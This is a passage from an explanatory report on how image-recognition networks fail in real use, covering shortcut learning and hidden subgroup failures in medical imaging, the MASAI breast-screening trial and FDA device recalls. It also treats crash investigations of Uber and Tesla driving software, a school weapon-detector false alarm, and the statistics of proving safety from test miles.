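A proof covers only the changes it specifies. If fog brightened every value of an ImageNet picture by a tenth of the brightness range, the total change would be 39, about 60 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Even moving the picture by one pixel can fall outside the guarantee, since the total change is about 19 if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05. Researchers can certify other sets of changes, but they first have to describe them mathematically, which is easier for a rotation than for a dirty lens.

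A proof also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. A hospital could run randomised smoothing on its own X-rays and get a valid radius for each one, even if its scanner differs from those used for the training images. But if the network mistakes a mark from the new scanner for a sign of disease, the proof guarantees only that the wrong answer will stay the same under small changes to the image. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to measure it.

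## Medical imaging: external validation, field studies and trials

Researchers study medical imaging networks at several stages. They run the networks on stored X-rays from other hospitals, edit images to find out what the networks rely on, watch nurses use them in clinics, and compare patients in randomised trials. Many networks have failed at the early stages, but one commercial system, used alongside radiologists, has done well in a large trial.

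### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

External validation means testing a network on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on X-rays from the first two sources and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

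| Training images | AUC, new patients from the same source | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both sites scored 0.931 on their patients combined, but only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone. Those separate scores are about the same as those of the networks trained at one site, so the 0.931 doesn't show that using more data improved the network.

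The mixed test set was easier because the hospital itself predicted the disease. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score, counting ties as half,

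0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86

Zech and colleagues found that predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network can easily apply this rule because it can identify the hospital from the image. One that they trained to do so was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right gave strong clues, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of NIH images, 36 of 49 regions were each enough, on average, to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

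To test whether this caused the gap, the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

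Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores on its X-rays are uncertain. The network trained on both sources did best there, and pooling the data may have helped a little. It was still far from useful for screening, because at a threshold that caught 38 of the 39 cases, it also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards in every test image, because the two used portable scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis.

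### How common the losses are

Most networks lose some accuracy at new sites, but the amount varies. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller review from 2025, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that all six networks it covered did worse on outside data. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the network correctly clears. One fracture classifier, developed on younger patients, gave many more false alarms on older ones.

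These reviews can include only networks that someone tested elsewhere. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, published in October 2026, found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered did any external validation. Those that did reported slightly higher accuracy than the rest, perhaps because teams with strong networks are more willing to test them elsewhere. The typical loss of accuracy could therefore be larger than the published one.

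### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays and skin photographs

A lower score at a new hospital does not show what the network was relying on. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, looked for the cause in networks that detect COVID-19. As was common at the time, they took 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and about 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Since each source supplied only one kind of case, any difference between the sources predicted the label.

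The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Valencia. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks trained on the Valencia images and tested on the first collection, although all the Valencia images came from one region.

Heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the network's answer often highlighted the letters marking left and right. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether these markers affected the answer by swapping them between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, leaving the lungs unchanged. The odds of COVID-19 the network gave rose about a millionfold for the X-ray without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the other. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four changed either answer as much.

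External validation can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even on images from new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays passed through the body front to back or back to front. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network can use it and still pass external validation. The team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on such cues.

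Better data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast. These cues separated the COVID-19 cases from the others in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was part of the Valencia data. DeGrave and colleagues found shortcuts in that data after combining it with another source, so a dataset that passes a test for two cues can still contain others.

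In 2021, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans and found none fit for clinical use. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* lists their reasons, including small or badly mixed datasets and too little validation.

Photographs of skin also contain shortcuts. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they remove it, so ink may be more common in pictures of melanomas. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that Winkler and colleagues found a network rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when they had markings next to them, which significantly lowered its specificity.

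### Good averages, dangerous exceptions

Some shortcuts work at almost every hospital but still make a network much less useful. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detects collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung already showed one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

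The network did worst on patients whose collapsed lung had not been treated with a chest drain. These patients most needed a diagnosis, because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. Testing the network at another hospital might not reveal this weakness, because doctors there use drains too.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. A class contains subgroups that nobody labelled, and the average hides poor results on some of them. They found a milder case in a network for hip fractures, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and about a third of the misses. A tired doctor is also most likely to overlook these fractures.

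Experts can find such subgroups by labeling them in advance, but only the ones they think of. A radiologist found the drain problem by looking through the network's mistakes. Software can also cluster images by their values in the network's last layers and compare the clusters' error rates. In the NIH data, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method did not separate the known subgroups.

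*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training tends to make a network insensitive to differences that don't affect the label, such as scanner settings, so its internal values may not show them even when they cause errors. Comparing groups by age, sex or skin colour avoids this problem if the hospital has recorded these details. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports one such comparison, in which the Dice score for outlining skin lesions was 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin.

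### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who may take ten weeks to reply. Google built a network that could answer within ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied what happened when nurses at 11 clinics used it (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

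Google had designed the network to reject poor pictures instead of classifying them. Nurses often worked in bad light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the network rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. If a network finds 90% of the disease in the pictures it accepts but rejects a fifth of all pictures, it finds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the disease by itself. What happens to patients whose pictures are rejected depends on how the clinic follows up.

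The study found problems that would not appear in a test on stored images. At first, its rules sent everyone with a rejected picture to an eye doctor. Some patients had to take another day off work and travel to a different clinic, even when the nurse saw nothing wrong in the picture. The team then changed the rules so that specialists first reviewed the rejected pictures and the patients' records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Slow internet connections also caused delays because the network ran on remote servers. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

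Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The network detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity, or recall), compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image. Specificity was about 95% for both. The study did not test whether fewer people went blind.

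Poor image quality is a problem outside Thailand too. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that, in a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software's risk score determined whether a second did too. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

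Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected with AI support, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But extra detections do not prove a benefit, since some small cancers would never have caused symptoms. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the results.

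| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore does not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although some news reports presented the reduction as proven. It was designed to test whether AI was at most 20% worse than standard reading, and it showed this because the whole interval lies below that limit. This result supports using AI to save radiologists' time.

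The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so screening must have found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Screening with AI therefore found roughly 80 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by about 11. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught, in which case some women gained from earlier treatment. Others may be harmless, and treating them would do more harm than good. Later screening rounds could help to distinguish the two.

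There were 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without. This is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present the difference as descriptive, not as the result of a statistical test.

The software was Transpara, a commercial product from ScreenPoint Medical, according to Femtech Insider. Published accounts of earlier versions describe convolutional networks that look for calcium deposits and soft-tissue lumps, but the weights and training images are not public. Outside researchers can't repeat on it the marker-swap test that DeGrave and colleagues ran on their own networks. The trial is evidence for this product in this screening programme, so a hospital can't assume another company's network would do as well.

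### Missing studies and recalls

Few products have had similar testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology, and according to the title of a 2026 article, three have been tested on patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Nearly all reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a trial on new patients.

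Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared the recall rates of 903 such devices.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study were recalled about three times as often as devices with one, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Devices that combine software with hardware had a much higher risk of recall than software alone. In a model that adjusted for such differences, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

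Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger link, with devices without reported validation having 2.8 times the odds of a recall. They counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm these figures.

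Both studies cover all kinds of AI device, and some recalls had causes unrelated to a network's accuracy, such as physical hazards. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. Staff will notice a broken scanner much sooner than a tumour the software missed, which may come to light years later, if at all.

Even when a study is reported, it may not give separate results for different patient groups. Of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study, only one had separate results by sex and two had them by age, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

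### When the scanner changes

A network that passes its tests can lose accuracy later if the hospital replaces a scanner or updates its image-processing software. There is little direct evidence on this, because most studies compare different scanners or hospitals at one point in time, as with the tissue slides in WILDS, and do not follow one hospital through a change.

A new scanner can make a network miss more cases without changing its AUC. Suppose the network's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 2 for patients with a disease and 0 for those without, and the hospital acts on scores above 1. The network finds 84% of cases and raises a false alarm for 16% of healthy patients. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.5, the network finds only 69% of cases, but false alarms also fall to 7%, so staff might think it had improved. The AUC stays at 0.92 because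 the ranking of the patients hasn't changed, so a report that gives only the AUC wouldn't show the problem.

A common automatic warning method raises an alarm when the network's internal values for an image are far from those for the training images. It catches large differences, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* notes that subtle changes in how a scanner takes pictures can reduce accuracy without triggering the alarm. A hospital that changes its equipment would need to recheck sensitivity and specificity at its own threshold, on newly labelled images.

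### What a clinician's check can catch

The software in MASAI may share many weaknesses with the networks in the X-ray studies, but those weaknesses were less likely to cause harm in MASAI. Trained staff took standard views of one part of the body. When the software gave a low risk score, one radiologist still read the images instead of two, and could find a cancer that the software had missed.

The benefit of having a specialist check the network's results depends on how the clinic combines the two readings. In the Thai study, the network missed 8.6% of the sight-threatening cases and the specialists missed 15.2%. If their mistakes were independent and a clinic referred every patient flagged by either, it would miss 0.086 × 0.152 = 1.3% of cases, but the false-alarm rate would rise from about 5% to 9%. If the clinic always followed the specialist's decision, it would miss 15.2%, more than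 with the network alone.

Radiologists and networks are also unlikely to make errors independently, because subtle fractures are hard for both, and a radiologist who trusts the software may look less carefully at an image it has marked as normal. In Ren, Zheng and colleagues' data, problems with how people use the devices were the most common type, reported for 12 of 43 recalled devices.

Clinicians can't correct the software's mistakes on images they never see, and may correct them too late if the software decides when they see each image. Suppose an emergency department uses the collapsed-lung network to sort its X-rays by urgency. A patient with a collapsed lung but no chest drain may get a low score, and a radiologist who would have recognised the condition at once may not open the image for hours.

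## Investigations of failures on roads and in public places

Accident investigators start from the harm and work back through sensors, software and people to find out what failed. Their reports contain little about convolution specifically, because manufacturers seldom publish their networks, which may be partly or wholly transformers. The reports are more useful for showing what happens when other software or a person has to act on a wrong or uncertain output.

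### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with 11 cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software was driving while an employee supervised from the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

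| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
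| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg in good time and tracked her until the crash. But whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. Two positions half a second apart are enough to show that something is moving sideways, but with only one, the software had to predict her movement from the label. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the software's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

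A detection benchmark would count most of this as detecting the object but misclassifying it. It would not test the rule that discarded the object's motion history when its class changed.

The delay used up the time available for braking. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. From 20 m/s (about 45 mph), a car within those limits travels about 26 metres while the braking builds and another 16 metres before it stops. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that point the software still predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

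The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the car could not avoid a crash within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

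Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software controlled the car, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

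The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely reviewed the recordings that could have shown how often she looked down. According to the NTSB, an operator watching the road would probably have had time to react, but the alert came too late for anyone to use.

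Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after relabelling it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. This is a useful check that the known fault is gone, but weak evidence about how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian, because the engineers already knew what Herzberg did.

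### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) steers and brakes using cameras alone, and the driver is responsible for supervising it. In October 2024 the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian.

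In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

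The benchmarks with artificial fog and blur measure how much accuracy falls, while NHTSA is investigating whether the car detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver in time. Tesla introduced software to do this when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

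Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA said in March that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked about the visibility software much as a researcher would ask about a classifier, requesting the numbers of true and false alarms, the thresholds, and how many training images show fog, glare or dust. It also asked whether Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility and what it gave up to do so, the same trade-off behind Uber's one-second pause.

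NHTSA also asks Tesla why it changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any safety tests of the changes. These changes make false alarms less annoying, but a distracted driver could more easily miss a real one. The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each overstates what the system can do.

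Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. Those answers include the details of each crash and the changes meant to reduce false braking. A Digital Trends chronology published after mid-October lists no recall or closure since the March upgrade.

Outsiders may not see much of the evidence that regulators receive. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked for confidential treatment of one entire reply, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks the same protection for data on eight reported incidents.

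### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk before the company removed radar from its cars that rain or sun could blind the cameras. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk responded to such criticism by accepting that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than information, so removing it made the car safer. Electrek objects that high-resolution radar has been available for years.

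Whether a second sensor helps depends partly on how the software combines the two. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 10% of stopped cars and a radar misses 20%, that their errors are independent, and that each raises a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches of road.

| Rule | Stopped cars missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports a car | 2% | about 2% |
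| Brake only if both do | 28% | 0.01% |

Musk's argument has some merit if radar gives so many false alarms that engineers must ignore it or require the camera and radar to agree. The case for radar is strongest in the conditions NHTSA is investigating, because fog and glare affect cameras much more than radar.

The Uber crash supports both sides to some extent. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before. The additional sensors gave the software more than three extra seconds, which it did not use effectively.

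According to NHTSA, in April 2025 Tesla announced another way to handle glare, called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the resulting loss of camera performance. The agency has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the claim is right, fog and dust can block light before it reaches the camera, and better processing can't restore that light.

NHTSA has also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. That fits the title, but the contents are not public.

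### Pedestrians at night

On a test track, researchers can change one condition at a time, which crash investigators cannot do. In a study published in January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, drove three 2023 models towards a pedestrian dummy in the dark at 25 mph, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once.

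Reflective strips, like those on roadworkers' clothes, could make the results worse. They help human drivers recognise a person at night, but a bright pattern on a dark background may look unlike the pedestrians in a system's training images. This explanation is a guess, because the IIHS could not inspect the software. The Subaru used two forward cameras and no forward radar, while the other two cars combined a camera with radar. The results from three cars are not evidence against radar, but they show that the number of sensor types is a poor guide to performance.

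Data from ordinary driving point to the same weakness. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Those with it had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but she found no sign of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, where drivers need the most help.

Detectors may also miss some groups of people more often than others. In a 2023 study, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight research detectors on street photographs and labelled the pedestrians by age, sex and skin tone. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, probably in part because a child fills fewer pixels. In the first version of the study, the miss rate was also about 7.5 percentage points higher for people with darker skin. The evidence on skin tone is weaker, because far fewer pedestrians had a skin-tone label than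 an age label, and the revised abstract emphasises age instead.

An earlier study by Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern in 2019 also found lower detection accuracy for darker-skinned pedestrians, by about 5 points on average. Both studies used published detectors and single images. A production car may have better training data and has several chances to detect each person, so the gaps are not estimates of the difference in crash risk. The findings still give car makers good reason to measure miss rates by group, which outsiders can't do without access to the software.

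### A crisp packet in Maryland

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's software, which searched the school's camera images for weapons, had flagged him when he was holding an empty crisp packet.

After the network raised a false alert, the school system's security staff reviewed it, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who had also received the alert, did not realise that they had cancelled it and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local police.

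Omnilert said the system had worked as intended by passing a possible threat to people for rapid verification. That fairly describes the software's role, but it leaves out how many false alarms schools have to handle. Suppose cameras observe 100,000 students a day and the software wrongly flags one in 100,000. Over 180 school days, it would raise 180 false alarms. If a real gun came into view twice a year and the software caught it both times, only 2 of the 182 alerts, or about 1%, would be real.

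Besides raising the confidence threshold, a school can change what happens after an alert, for example by blocking calls to the police until a reviewer has confirmed the weapon, though this delays the police response when the gun is real.

Omnilert's software was also in use at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student shot and killed another student. It did not detect the gun, which the school district said was not visible enough to the cameras. Changing the detection threshold could not have fixed that, and testing the software on pictures of guns would not have shown the problem, because such a test leaves out guns that the cameras do not capture.

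### Crash rates without causes

Case reports omit the number of times the same system met similar conditions without an accident, which is needed to calculate an accident rate. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so Uber's safe runs provided almost no evidence about the risk of killing someone. One death is also too few to give a reliable rate.

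The nine Tesla crashes have a similar problem. A useful rate would be

crashes in poor visibility with FSD on / miles driven in poor visibility with FSD on

and one would compare it with the rate for people driving in the same conditions. The numerator is uncertain because NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but that request does not separate foggy miles from clear ones, and it starts after the fatal crash. The figure of 3.2 million vehicles is the number that the inquiry covers, not the number that have driven into fog with FSD on.

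Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar, publishes the kind of data that the case reports lack. In 2025 its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The result depends on how well the researchers matched the roads and corrected for minor crashes that people never report, and the company has an interest in it. Still, errors in matching would have to be very large to explain differences of this size.

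Death rates are harder to compare. At the US average rate, 56.7 million miles of driving would result in about 0.7 deaths, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 50% chance of having no deaths over that distance. The injury results make a lower death rate plausible but do not establish it.

Crash rates also don't show why Waymo's cars crash less. They differ from Tesla's in their sensors, detailed maps, limited service areas, cautious driving and access to remote staff. The low rate is evidence that the combination works well on those streets, but not of how much lidar contributes or whether cameras alone could do as well under the same restrictions. Investigations can't always establish the cause of a crash either. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends notes that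 investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

Vehicles with a low crash rate can also make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such cases, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In an earlier case in Atlanta, the car stopped and then drove around the bus, so it had evidently detected something in its way. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and crash rates don't include them. The Austin district found its cases because its buses carry cameras that record passing traffic.

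## Testing before release, monitoring in use, and safety standards

A new system has no crash record when its developer decides whether to release it. Engineers therefore write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. When the system relies on an imperfect network, they usually argue that serious failures are rare in tests, that software detects many of the situations in which the network is unreliable, that other parts of the system catch most of the remaining errors, and that the developer has followed recognised standards.

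### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without failing. If its chance of failing in each trial is p, then

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. A detector that finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test might still miss one in 1,000.

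In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for RAND, an American research institute. Road deaths in the United States ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

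Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably not pass. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, with only a 22% chance of none. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more demanding claims, all with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
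|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no case occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, which is why Waymo's 56.7 million miles could say much more about injuries.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and two car-industry studies for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This doesn't affect the 275-million-mile estimate, which comes from the exact formula, and it barely affects the 11-billion-mile estimate, because about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance. The inaccuracy matters more for a fleet that is far safer than human drivers. For a fleet that halves the death rate, the bell-curve formula gives about 500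 million miles for an even chance of proving that it is safer than human drivers. An exact calculation gives about 840 million, so the formula underestimates the distance needed in this case.

### When the bound lapses

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. If a camera records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds and they all show the same three pedestrians, the test is closer to three trials than to 3,000.

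It also assumes that the system will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the test. Suppose 1% of the 275 million test miles were in fog. The bound for fog alone is 3 deaths in 2.75 million miles, or 109 per 100 million, a hundred times the overall bound. If the test included no fog, it gives no bound for fog. A company that moves the fleet to a foggier city therefore can't assume the original bound still holds.

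Software updates cause the same problem. If the hundred cars received a new network every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. That is only enough to show that its death rate is less than about 150 times the human rate. The developer can combine the miles from successive versions only by showing that no update made the driving more dangerous. An unchanged benchmark score doesn't show this because, as the experiments with random seeds showed, two networks with the same score can behave differently in unusual conditions.

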